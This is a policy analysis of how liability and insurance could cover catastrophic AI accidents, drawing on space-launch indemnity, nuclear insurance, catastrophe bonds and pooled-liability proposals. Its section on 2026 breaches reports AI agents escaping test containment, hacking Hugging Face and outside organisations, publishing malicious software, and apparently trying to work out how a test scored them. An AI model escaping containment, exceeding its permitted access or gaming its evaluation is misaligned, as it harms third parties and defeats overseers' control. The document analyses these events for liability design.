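Section 50914 of Title 51 of the U.S. Code requires a launch company to insure up to the maximum probable loss or show that it could pay that amount itself. The requirement can't exceed $500 million for third-party claims or $100 million for government property. If insurers won't sell that much at a reasonable cost, the company needs only as much as is available at such a cost. If insurers suddenly withdrew cover, as they did in 2001, the requirement would therefore fall, and launches would not necessarily have to stop.

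The policy must also protect the company's customers and contractors, the government, and the government's contractors. As with the insurance for an American reactor site, victims can sue several companies, but the money comes from one source.

The launch company, its customers and their contractors also sign cross-waivers, agreeing not to sue one another over damage to their own property or injuries to their own employees. If a faulty rocket destroys a $300 million satellite, the satellite's owner can't sue the launch company or the maker of the faulty part, and has to rely on its own insurance. The government signs a similar waiver, but only for losses that exceed the insurance on its property.

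Like channelling in nuclear power, the waivers save money on insurance but give suppliers less reason to be careful. Launch companies still have a strong reason to demand good parts, because satellite owners can avoid unreliable rockets and their insurers can charge more to cover launches on them. People on the ground haven't signed a waiver, so they can sue anyone responsible.

GAO found that the required insurance averaged about $82 million per launch and that insurers would generally provide up to about $500 million. It concluded that insurers could take over part of the government's layer. But it warned that the amount and price of cover could change quickly after a large loss, as happened to airlines.

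### What the government may pay

Above the company's insurance, the government may pay third-party claims of up to another $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars. GAO (2012) put this limit at about $2.7 billion at the time, and consumer price inflation has raised it to roughly $4 billion in 2026. The statute still caps private insurance at $500 million, so inflation has raised the government's possible share but not the company's.

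The company is liable again for anything above the government's layer, as SpacePolicyOnline's *GAO Wants FAA To Update Method for Calculating Liability Insurance Requirements* explains. The launch scheme is therefore an indemnity without a liability cap. The table applies the scheme to three accidents, assuming that victims win all their claims, insurance covers $100 million, and the government's layer is $4 billion.

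| Harm to third parties | Insurance pays | Government pays, if Congress agrees | Company owes, if Congress agrees | Company owes, if Congress refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 million | $60 million | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| $2 billion | $100 million | $1.9 billion | Nothing | $1.9 billion |
| $6 billion | $100 million | $4 billion | $1.9 billion | $5.9 billion |

A start-up with $200 million in assets could pay only a small part of the amounts in the last column. If Congress refused to pay, victims of the $2 billion accident would receive at most $300 million, or 15 percent of their losses.

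The government will not pay for harm caused by the company's own wilful misconduct. But it can pay from the first dollar when the company's policy excludes a risk that nobody will insure at a reasonable price, according to *United States payment of excess third-party liability claims* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal rules. If insurers stopped covering cyberattacks on rockets, for example, the government could be responsible for the whole claim.

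American companies conducted 154 launches in 2024. If the FAA's simulations are right and each launch has a 1-in-10-million chance of causing claims that exceed its insurance, the government's expected cost is at most about $60,000 a year. The committee's threshold would raise that to about $600,000. But the safety record doesn't rule out that the simulations understate the risk by a factor of 1,000, in which case the expected cost could be $60 million a year even at the present threshold.

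Launch companies defend the indemnity partly by citing foreign competition. GAO told Congress that China, France and Russia placed no limit on what their governments would pay. An American company without an indemnity might lose customers to a rival with one, even if neither expects an accident.

### A promise that needs a vote

The government's indemnity is in force but temporary. Congress created it in 1988 with an expiry date, which it has extended many times, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *SASC Tees Up Extension of FAA Learning Period and Third Party Indemnification*. For a period Congress tended to extend it one year at a time, and Resources' *Space Launch Risk Redux* compared the renewals to an annual winter ritual. The latest extension, in U.S. Congress' *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act* (2024), moved the expiry date from September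 2025 to September 2028, SpaceNews reported. If Congress let the indemnity lapse, companies would still have to buy insurance and sign cross-waivers, but they would owe everything above their insurance.

Even while the indemnity is in force, the government pays only if Congress approves a compensation plan and provides the money. The President must send Congress the plan within 90 days after a court finds that claims may exceed the insurance. The statute also limits a plan to $1.5 billion for a single accident. It adjusts the government's overall limit for inflation but does not mention inflation for the plan limit. On a strict reading, Congress would have to pass further legislation to pay the full $4 billion.

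No launch accident has tested whether Congress would pay. Congress acted within eleven days of the September 2001 attacks, which the whole country had watched and which put every airline in danger. It raised the rail liability cap for victims of the 2015 Philadelphia crash, but not for victims of the Chatsworth crash. Victims of a rocket accident would probably get help if the damage were large and visible, but neither a launch company nor an injured person who needs money for treatment before Congress votes can count on that.

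## What private insurers can cover and price for AI

Rocket companies can usually buy the insurance that American law requires for a launch, but frontier developers would struggle to buy similar insurance for an AI catastrophe. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds to cover multi-billion dollar AI lawsuits* recounts a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, which would pay for 3 percent of a $10 billion accident. OpenAI was also considering setting aside investors' money to pay for lawsuits itself.

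### Policies on sale

AI developers buy the same business policies as other technology companies. General liability insurance covers injuries and property damage, errors and omissions insurance covers customers' losses from faulty work, and cyber insurance covers breaches. Most of these policies don't mention AI, so insurers may owe money for AI losses they never priced. The industry calls this silent cover. Aon estimates it makes up more than 90 percent of the AI risk insurers carry, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times.

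Silent cover would probably pay little after a catastrophe. Trout expects existing policies to exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. If an AI agent shut down power companies, the insurer could use the infrastructure exclusion to refuse payment. Policies also limit the payment for each incident, however many lawsuits it leads to.

A few insurers sell policies specifically for AI, including Munich Re, which covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. Some AI policies have conditions that would be awkward for a frontier developer. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes policies that cover only a listed model used for its declared purpose, and others that exclude "black-box" systems the customer can't explain. Nobody can fully explain how a large neural network reaches its outputs, so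 an insurer could apply that exclusion to almost any frontier model.

Based on conversations with insurers, Trout thinks a developer might get a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover at an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit. He expects insurers to stop offering cover much above $500 million. A $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Ignoring expenses, the insurer would break even if it paid the full limit once every 10 to 17 years, compared with about 450 years for the private insurance on an American reactor site. Trout also estimates that one company could buy up to $20 billion of insurance, but this is an upper bound based on the largest policies in industries insurers know well. For now, a realistic private first layer for AI is probably $300 million to $500 million per developer.

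Anthropic gave investors a similar warning when it registered to sell shares on 26 October 2026 (the date given in IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*). National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes the company saying that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity for a catastrophic AI incident. But companies selling shares have good reason to list every risk they can think of, so its warning is weaker evidence than the prices insurers gave Trout.

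### Exclusions for AI losses

Three large American insurers, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, asked state regulators in 2025 for permission to exclude AI losses from corporate insurance policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. WR Berkley's proposed wording would exclude claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*.

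In January 2026 Verisk, which writes the standard forms that most American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. National Law Review's *Client Alert* explains that form CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Form CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, so the policy still covers physical harm. A third form, CG 35 08, applies to product liability policies. Verisk is considering further exclusions for AI agents.

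By the middle of 2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states. This number overstates how much coverage insurers have withdrawn, because filing an exclusion only gives an insurer the option to use it, and some insurers, such as AIG, adopt Verisk's standard forms automatically. Bloomberg Law describes the use of these exclusions as limited, and Jones Day's *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026) advises businesses that their ordinary policies still cover many AI losses. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that it will recommend competitors to clients whose insurer imposes an AI exclusion.

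If insurers widely adopt these exclusions, AI developers could face more claims. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot gives a customer dangerous advice. If the pharmacy's policy excludes generative AI and the pharmacy can't pay, the customer has a stronger reason to sue the company that made the model.

### Pricing a risk without a loss history

An insurer with no past claims can imagine specific accidents and estimate the probability and cost of each. Insurers already do this for terrorism, and they use physical models of storms to estimate hurricane damage. The next table applies the method to a developer that wants $300 million of cover, using invented scenarios and probabilities.

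| Accident | Harm to others | Chance per year | Insurer's expected payment per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty update corrupts customers' records | $100 million | 1 in 50 | $2 million |
| An agent breaks into other companies' systems | $600 million | 1 in 300 | $1 million |
| An agent shuts down hospitals and power companies | $10 billion | 1 in 1,000 | $0.3 million |

The total is $3.3 million a year, or 1.1 percent of the limit. The prices Trout heard from insurers are five to nine times higher, probably because insurers have little reason to trust such probabilities.

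The $300 million limit makes the policy much easier to price, because the insurer pays $300 million whether the worst accident costs $10 billion or $100 billion. The insurer could also exclude power companies and hospitals, which would remove the last row.

But a low limit gives the insurer little reason to try to prevent catastrophes. Suppose an inspection finds that a better shutdown system would halve the chance of the two larger accidents. The system would prevent an average of $6 million of harm a year but save the insurer only $650,000. Even if the insurer passed on that entire saving, the developer's discount would equal about 11 percent of the harm prevented.

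*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that insurers share records of AI incidents to improve their estimates, and that governments require companies to disclose severe incidents. It also proposes a voluntary database of anonymous reports, similar to the one NASA runs for aviation. Such records would go out of date quickly. The paper notes that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete is doubling about every four months, so last year's incidents may involve much less capable systems.

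They therefore suggest testing each system and using its score to set the premium, much as a cyber insurer might pay someone to try to break into a customer's network. This could help an insurer tell a careless developer from a careful one. But turning a test score into the probability of a $600 million accident still requires accident data or a guess.

### When one model fails for everyone

Trout and colleagues report that three companies provide the models behind more than 80 percent of AI deployments. Suppose an insurer covers 3,000 businesses for $2 million each, and a third of them use each company's model. If one model fails for all its users, the insurer could owe $2 billion at once. For this kind of accident, the insurer has only three separate risks, so adding customers who use the same models would increase the possible loss without spreading the risk.

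Sharing the loss with other insurers helps less than usual, because their customers use the same three models. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could handle one $400 million loss, but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims caused by an error at one AI provider.

Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by failures at model providers until they can model those losses. That would make ordinary AI policies safer to sell, but businesses would then have to bear the losses or try to recover them from the developer. Insuring frontier developers is also difficult because there are too few of them for their losses to average out.

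### How well insurers have priced disasters

In a 2025 study, Trout examined four kinds of insurance in which a single event can produce enormous claims. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up that could benefit from compulsory insurance but did not fund the study.

| Insurance | Had insurers planned for the risk? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Yes | Claims were 32.4 percent of premiums in 2017, despite two worldwide attacks |
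| Nuclear | Yes | Profitable, and no accident has used up a site's policy |
| Pandemic (life insurance) | Yes | Insurers coped fairly well with COVID-19 |
| Pandemic (business interruption insurance) | No | Heavy losses, partly because courts rejected some insurers' exclusions |
| Terrorism | No | $32.5 billion of losses in 2001, after which the price of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold |

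Trout concludes that insurers price a disaster fairly well once they have recognised that it could happen, even with little data. That conclusion relies partly on hindsight. Insurers had already lost hundreds of millions of dollars to terrorist attacks before 2001, but they had not acted on that warning.

The cyber result is also less impressive than it looks, because insurers kept their losses down partly by excluding catastrophes. Some of the losses from the larger 2017 attack, NotPetya, fell on ordinary property policies, and silent AI cover could expose insurers to unexpected losses in the same way. Cyber claims rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes mainly to the pandemic. He accepts that good results across all customers are weak evidence that insurers can tell which customers are dangerous.

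The nuclear evidence is more encouraging. A 1981 study calculated that insurers' premiums implied serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 reactor-years, while a 1975 government report had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of accident data found that the insurers' figure was closer. Premiums also include an allowance for uncertainty, so part of the difference may have been caution, which may itself be useful when insuring a new technology.

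### Can insurers make developers safer?

Insurers may also prevent accidents, an idea that legal scholars call regulation by insurance. Trout's study asks when insurance reduces harm compared with liability alone, even after allowing for moral hazard. There must first be a problem for insurers to correct, such as overconfidence or a race for market share. He thinks such problems are worst for rare disasters that hurt third parties, because customers already punish companies for bad products. He then looks for conditions that lead insurers to make an effort:

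- The insurer has a few large customers, so inspecting them costs little compared with their premiums. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get much more attention.
- A claim could be large enough to threaten the insurer, and it arrives soon after the mistake. Asbestos claims arrived decades later, when higher premiums could no longer change anyone's behaviour.
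- Liability is clear and strict, so preventing harm works better than preparing for court.
- The insurer specialises in the industry, or is a mutual, which means its customers own it.
- The insurer has few competitors, so they can't copy its safety research and undercut its prices.

The studies of environmental liability that Trout cites partly support this. Insurance reduced harm from catastrophic risks such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, but for frequent, minor pollution it had little benefit and sometimes made companies less careful.

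Frontier AI meets the first condition because it has few developers and they are rich, but it doesn't meet the others by default. Trout therefore expects little benefit from a law that makes many AI companies buy $100 million of general cover. He would instead require only the leading developers to buy at least $2 billion of insurance specifically for catastrophes. Because no insurer is likely to offer such cover alone, he expects the developers to form a mutual insurer, or the government to push insurers into a pool.

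Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are more sceptical in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). In Trout's account, they argue that monitoring customers is expensive, and that rivals can benefit from safety improvements an insurer pays for. Customers may also resent being told what to do, and an insurer that gives safety advice could be sued over it. But they agree that mutuals and specialist insurers can reduce losses.

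In 2024 Trout argued that these obstacles would not apply to AI catastrophes. Insurers would have to pool their money to offer enough cover, so they would not compete with each other, and compulsory insurance would stop customers from leaving. He expected the pool to inspect developers, fund safety research and lobby for stricter rules, as car insurers once lobbied for compulsory airbags.

His later study gives a good reason to doubt part of this. Courts can find a whole industry negligent, as in the tugboat case, but in practice they often compare a company with its competitors. A pool that insures every developer can therefore keep claims down by keeping the industry's standards low. Safety research that raised the standard would make the pool's other customers easier to sue. So the pool would have a much stronger reason to lobby for safety under strict liability than under negligence.

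Insurers can also reduce claims without reducing harm. Trout cites research by Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers helped customers hire lawyers who buried damaging information. Something similar could happen with AI. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that insurance could strengthen the industry's voluntary safety agreement. He said an insurer could in some cases refuse to cover executives' personal liability if staff had reported a safety problem internally. This might make executives fix problems, but it would also give them a reason to discourage staff from writing problems down.

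Even an honest insurer may be unable to judge how careful an AI developer is. Trout accepts this but thinks premiums could depend on things that are easy to check, such as how widely a developer's model is used. Such premiums would discourage developers from releasing risky systems too widely, but wouldn't reward them for making each system safer. An insurer could still refuse cover to a developer that lacked a particular safeguard, as cyber insurers do with customers that don't use multi-factor authentication.

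### The nuclear industry's inspectors

American nuclear power is the best example of insurers acting as safety inspectors. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, who inspect plants and send recommendations to the owners. They also give each plant an engineering rating, which can add a surcharge to its premium. Trout reports that these ratings agree with the NRC's findings and with a mostly private safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up to inspect itself.

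This suggests that the insurers can recognise a dangerous plant, or at least that they draw on the NRC's reports. The surcharge probably does little to make plants safer, because even a doubled premium would be very small compared with the cost to the owner of cleaning up its own plant after an accident. If the insurers have made plants safer, they probably did so through their inspections and advice.

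Nuclear utilities also own a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO inspects plants and spreads good practices among them. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1996), Joseph Rees describes a utility that ignored INPO's warnings. INPO shared the warnings with the utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

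This is the strongest evidence that companies can police one another, but some of the pressure on them came from the regulator. Rees and Neil Gunningham attribute the industry's success at regulating itself to peer pressure, the fear of losing public trust, and the constant possibility of government action. Every American reactor has faced all of these at once, along with insurers' inspections and the owner's fear of losing its plant. No similar group of reactors has operated without a regulator, so nobody can say how much of the improvement insurers or INPO would have achieved alone.

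An AI version of INPO would start with less power. The United States doesn't license frontier developers, so the institute couldn't report a reckless member to a regulator like the NRC. A mutual could refuse to insure that member, but this would be a serious threat only if the law made insurance compulsory.

### Catastrophe bonds

Trout and colleagues think AI policies with limits in the billions are possible by 2030 if the insurance industry cooperates on data, standards and modelling. Many of the authors work for insurers or brokers, and this is a hopeful forecast. Even so, they expect the largest AI disasters to need other sources of money, including catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a version for AI developers:

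1. The developer sets up a separate company to issue the bond.
2. Investors buy the bond, and the separate company keeps their money in safe assets.
3. The developer pays the investors a yearly fee, much like an insurance premium.
4. If a defined AI catastrophe happens, some or all of the money goes towards the damage, and the investors lose it.
5. If no catastrophe happens before the bond ends, the investors get their money back.

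The main advantage is that the money is in place before the accident, whereas under Price-Anderson, reactor owners pay most of their share afterwards, over several years.

AI Frontiers assumes that bond investors would lose an average of 2 percent of their money a year. Because the risk is new, it expects them to demand 10 to 14 percent a year, which is the 2 percent expected loss plus four to six times that amount. If five developers each paid $10 million a year toward a shared bond, the $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover, or 3.5 to 5 percent of a $10 billion loss. If each developer issued its own bond, it would have only $70 million to $100 million of cover.

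The proposal suggests that the market could later grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion. At the same rates, developers would then pay a combined $300 million to $700 million a year, which they would be unlikely to do voluntarily.

The 2 percent figure is a guess, and the price depends heavily on it. If the true figure were 0.2 percent, a fee of 12 percent would be 60 times the expected loss. If the true figure were 15 percent, investors would lose money on average. Investors would also tend to lose their bond money just as a disaster pushed down the price of their AI shares. They could protect themselves by betting against technology companies, but that costs money, and they would probably want a higher fee to cover it.

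The bond also needs a trigger, a precise definition of the event that releases the money. A court's award of damages would be an accurate trigger, but victims might wait years for it. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to a set amount of computing power, would release the money quickly. But it could pay out after an incident that hurt nobody, and pay nothing after a faulty update shut down hospitals. The bond could instead pay when AI losses across the whole industry passed a set total. Nobody would then have to prove which developer was responsible, but careless developers would get the same protection as careful ones.

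AI Frontiers suggests combining two approaches, so that a measured failure moves the money into a protected account and a court later decides whether to release it. This would keep the money safe during the lawsuit, but victims would still have to wait for the court's decision.

The proposal would reward safer developers by adjusting each one's yearly fee according to an independent safety index. No such index exists yet, and anyone building one would face the same problem as insurers, which is how to turn inspections and test scores into a probability. AI Frontiers also argues that if investors refused to buy the bonds at a plausible price, this would be a sign that the risk is higher than developers or regulators assume, but investors could equally refuse because they don't know what the risk is.

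## How a capped scheme for frontier AI developers would work

Private insurers might cover $300 million to $500 million per developer, so most of the money for a $10 billion accident has to come from elsewhere. Trout wants a law that makes developers strictly liable up to a cap and requires them to insure that liability. Friedman wants the other developers to pay whatever the responsible one can't. A fund that combined these proposals would look much like the one that owners of American nuclear reactors share.

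### Trout's liability rule

Trout's rule would apply only to a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that causes catastrophic losses or easily could have caused them. The developer's liability to third parties would then be strict, limited and exclusive.

The developer would lose most defences, but it could still argue that a victim wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit the damage. For example, a hospital that left a runaway agent connected for a week after a warning might lose part of its claim.

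The scheme would set the cap well above what developers can pay. Under exclusive liability, victims could sue only the developer, which would let insurers commit all their money to one company. Exclusive liability is closer to the legal channelling used outside the United States, although Trout presents it as the nuclear model.

Trout applies the scheme to developers because they can usually prevent a catastrophe more cheaply than their customers can, especially when a model acts on its own and the customer knows little about how it works. He also argues that this is fair because a frontier developer imposes far more risk on bystanders than they impose on it.

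### The insurance requirement

Trout would attach these terms to the $2 billion or more of catastrophe cover that each leading developer would need:

- Insurers could not exclude failures of critical infrastructure, harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or accidents caused by the widespread use of AI agents.
- The insurer would need a high financial rating, such as an A from the rating agency AM Best.
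- A developer could not use a captive, which is a subsidiary that insures only its parent company.
- If smaller developers also had to buy cover, the amount could depend on how much they use or sell AI.

The ban on captive insurers is the most debatable term. A captive leaves the parent's own money at stake, so it creates little moral hazard. It works much like Shavell's minimum asset requirement, which can be better than insurance when insurers can't observe how careful the developer is. Trout objects that a captive wouldn't correct its parent's overconfidence or fund safety research that also helps rivals. The ban therefore makes sense only if outside insurers can judge the risk better than the developer does, and they haven't yet shown that they can.

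Trout would use the threat of a compulsory insurance pool to push developers into forming a mutual insurer, which should cost them less because it returns its surplus to its members. A mutual could also borrow engineers from the developers, as nuclear industry bodies have done from utilities. Either the pool or the mutual would have to exist before insurance became compulsory, or developers would have to stop work because nobody would cover them.

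A $2 billion policy would pay only 2 percent of a $100 billion loss. A start-up with few assets would run out of money long before its payments reached a cap of $60 billion or $200 billion, so the cap would make little practical difference. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposed a separate government indemnity programme for losses that nobody can insure.

### Friedman's shared residual liability

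*Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (Friedman, 2025) instead proposes collecting the shortfall from the responsible developer's competitors. Friedman borrows the idea from American state guaranty associations, which make surviving insurers pay a failed insurer's claims.

Each developer's share would depend on how risky it is. Friedman suggests estimating this with a formula based on computing power, model size and AI revenue. The agency that insures American bank deposits sets banks' contributions in a similar way.

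Suppose a developer fails and leaves $30 billion of damages unpaid, and the formula gives its five rivals scores of 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5. They would owe $12 billion, $9 billion, $4.5 billion, $3 billion and $1.5 billion. If the riskiest rival had halved its score to 20, it would have owed $7.5 billion.

However, the formula uses computing power and revenue, which measure how much a developer does rather than how carefully it does it. The riskiest developer could halve its score by training smaller models, but building a better shutdown system wouldn't change its score. The formula would therefore affect developers' activity much more than their care.

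### When rivals start to pay

Friedman thinks the cleanest trigger is exhaustion, meaning that rivals pay nothing until the responsible developer runs out of money. The developer's assets work like an insurance deductible. In the earlier example of a $100 billion accident, a developer with $40 billion would still stand to lose all of it, so it would still spend $139 million a year on safety.

The difference is that the developer's rivals would owe the other $60 billion. With a 0.50 percent chance of the accident each year, five equal rivals would expect to pay $60 million a year each. If the developer spent another $1 million on safety, the rivals' expected payments would fall by about $1.5 million in total, so the five would pay for that precaution together. Each would save only $300,000, which is too little for any of them to pay for it alone.

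The proposal therefore works only if competitors act together. Friedman suggests agreements to share alignment technology (tools that keep AI systems behaving as intended), to accept outside audits, or to form a mutual insurer that offers more cover to members with better safeguards. Large American law firms have formed mutuals even though they compete fiercely. He would add an exemption from antitrust law, though an industry group that sets its own safety rules could use them to keep out newcomers.

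Friedman has doubts about the exhaustion rule because bankrupting a developer could interrupt valuable safety research, and a less scrupulous company might buy its models and hire its staff. The law could instead make rivals start paying once damages exceed a fixed sum or a percentage of the developer's resources, or when a public authority decides they should. Each of these alternatives would reduce how much the company that caused the accident has to pay.

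His best remedy for that moral hazard is to treat the rivals' money as a loan that the responsible developer must repay. The developer can then stay in business and still pay for the harm, provided it earns enough afterwards. He would also restrict its access to government grants and safe harbours. He expects the risk formula to help too, but the formula mainly reduces what a developer owes for other companies' accidents, so it gives the developer only a weak incentive to prevent its own.

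Friedman adds that any remaining moral hazard could be useful, because developers that fear a careless rival will watch it more closely. But they can do so only if they can see what the rival is doing, and companies racing to release the same product have good reasons to keep secrets from each other. A law that made developers share losses would probably also have to give someone the right to inspect their work.

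The amount developers pay for a rival's mistake also needs a limit. Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If developers had to share a loss of that size without limit, one company's mistake would bankrupt all of them.

### Defining the trigger

Under Trout's rule, victims of a Critical AI Occurrence wouldn't have to prove negligence, but the event would also trigger the cap on the developer's liability. After a $2 billion accident at a careful company, victims would argue that the event qualified. After a $300 billion accident caused by obvious negligence at a very rich company, the developer would argue that it qualified and the victims would disagree. An AI law could avoid this problem by following Price-Anderson, whose cap covers every reactor accident and whose trigger only removes defences.

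Trout suggests that the definition might use monetary thresholds, technical failures, types of threat, or the people and things affected, but he gives no numbers. Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states from an advocacy group, does. It would impose strict liability without a cap if an AI model caused any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths, or substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, in one event or across one developer's models over 12 months
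- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage over 12 months

Deaths are easy to count, but a test based on them misses a cyberattack that ruins companies without hurting anyone. Adding up deaths over 12 months also brings in slow harm. A medical chatbot whose bad advice killed two people a week would reach 100 deaths after 50 weeks. Those victims deserve compensation as much as any others, but a catastrophe insurer would be covering ordinary product failures, and nobody would know which rules applied to the earlier deaths until the total reached 100.

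A dollar threshold can cover many kinds of accident, but whether an accident meets it depends on which losses count. In the earlier $10 billion example, the $8 billion of lost business might not count towards the $1 billion threshold, because lost business is not clearly property damage. The infrastructure test would cover that accident anyway. But that test has no minimum loss, so a few hours without power in one city might also qualify, depending on how a court read "significant".

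A law could also base its trigger on both the size of the harm and the type of threat. Anthropic's draft federal bill combines the two, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The draft would let a judge block a model that posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A liability law could use the same wording as its trigger, though the draft uses it for blocking models rather than for liability. That trigger would miss other disasters, such as trading agents crashing a financial market.

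### The breaches of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The legal research institute LawAI (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed serious containment failures within a few weeks.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in the Hugging Face attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). Anthropic's models had meanwhile broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

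The table applies each definition to these breaches and to the invented $10 billion accident, in which a runaway agent shuts down hospitals, factories and power companies.

| Trigger | Hugging Face breach | Anthropic's three breaches | Invented $10 billion accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 deaths or 500 injuries | No | No | Only if enough people were hurt |
| More than $1 billion of property damage | No | No | Depends on whether lost business counts |
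| Significant disruption of critical infrastructure | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| A listed threat, plus $1 billion or more than 50 casualties | No | No | Yes |
| A listed threat, whatever the harm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Near miss | Arguable | Arguable | Yes, because the harm happened |

Baker Botts found no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths in the incidents that AI companies had recently disclosed, so none of those incidents would have met the tests based on actual harm.

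Trout's definition could have covered the Hugging Face breach, because it includes events that "easily could have caused" a catastrophe. Hundreds of agents attacked a company whose files many other businesses download, so the damage might have spread. But METR concluded that the agents' activity seemed mainly aimed at working out how the test scored them. A court would have to decide how much worse the breach could have become, without a measurement comparable to radiation levels outside a nuclear plant.

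Extending strict liability to near misses wouldn't cost developers much, since they would owe only for the harm that occurred. Hugging Face could recover the cost of its repairs without proving negligence, and insurers would get some claims data before a catastrophe. But a vague definition of a near miss would lead to lawsuits over small sums. A more sensible scheme could respond to near misses with an inspection and a higher premium, and reserve strict liability for serious harm.

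Even a duty to report incidents needs to define clearly which incidents count. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. OpenAI also hasn't said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty about what companies must report may be part of the reason.

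Breaches of this size are mostly a matter for ordinary liability law. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models that people misuse. The senators argue that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents.

### Harm through a malicious user

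Suppose someone uses an AI model to help make a pathogen, releases it, and causes $100 billion of harm. Even under strict liability, victims would have to prove that the model caused their losses. The developer could argue that the attacker also used published research and a laboratory, and might have succeeded without AI.

If the attacker had a 3 percent chance of success without the model and a 4 percent chance with it, three out of four successful attacks would have happened anyway, so there is a 25 percent chance that the model made the difference. Civil courts usually require more than 50 percent, so the victims would lose even though the model made a successful attack a third more likely. They could win only if it had more than doubled the attacker's chances. If the law instead made developers pay in proportion to the probability, this developer would owe 25 percent of the damages,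 or $25 billion.

Courts also ask whether the harm was too remote from the defendant's conduct. They may decide that it was if someone else's deliberate crime led to the harm, but they are less likely to do so if that crime was foreseeable. Trout points out that the AI industry has itself recognised that advanced AI could contribute to biological and other weapons, which should help victims show that such crimes were foreseeable.

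The Future of Life Institute bill would prevent a developer from arguing that its model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. One of the bill's stated purposes is to compensate victims without making them prove that no human was in control. But strict liability applies only to harm "caused by" a model, and the bill doesn't specify how those words apply when a criminal used the model as one of several tools.

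An essay by aashishreddy suggests transparency rules that would let investigators reconstruct what happened, along with legal presumptions about causation. For example, a court could presume causation if the developer's records showed that its model had given the attacker substantial help, and the developer could try to rebut that presumption. The law would have to require developers to keep those records, since they would otherwise have good reason to delete them.

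Trout thinks that, unless the law changes, developers are unlikely to be liable for some of the harm caused when many companies' agents interact, because nobody could attribute the damage to a particular company.

### A fund with six developers

If Congress copied the nuclear scheme for six developers, each would buy $1 billion of private insurance for its own accidents, which is two or three times what insurers would probably sell today. Each would also promise to pay a retrospective premium of up to $10 billion after an accident at any of the six. One accident could therefore draw on $61 billion, and the law would cap liability at that amount.

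| | $20 billion loss | $100 billion loss | $100 billion loss, responsible developer insolvent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Retrospective premiums | $19 billion | $60 billion | $50 billion |
| Each paying developer's share | About $3.2 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Unpaid | Nothing | $39 billion | $49 billion |

The last column shows what happens if the insolvent developer pays nothing. The other five could still cover the loss from the $20 billion accident by paying $3.8 billion each, but victims of the $100 billion accident would collect only 51% of their losses. Trout and colleagues propose that the government pay losses above the private layers.

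The responsible developer would pay about 17 cents of each dollar beyond the first $1 billion, up to its $10 billion limit. This is a stronger incentive than the one cent the owner of a single reactor pays, but still weak. On the invented safety curve used earlier, a developer that can lose at most $10 billion spends nothing on safety.

The fund would especially benefit a company as rich as Alphabet, which could pay for the whole $100 billion accident itself. Under the fund, Alphabet would pay $10 billion and its five rivals would pay a total of $50 billion, leaving victims with $39 billion in uncompensated losses.

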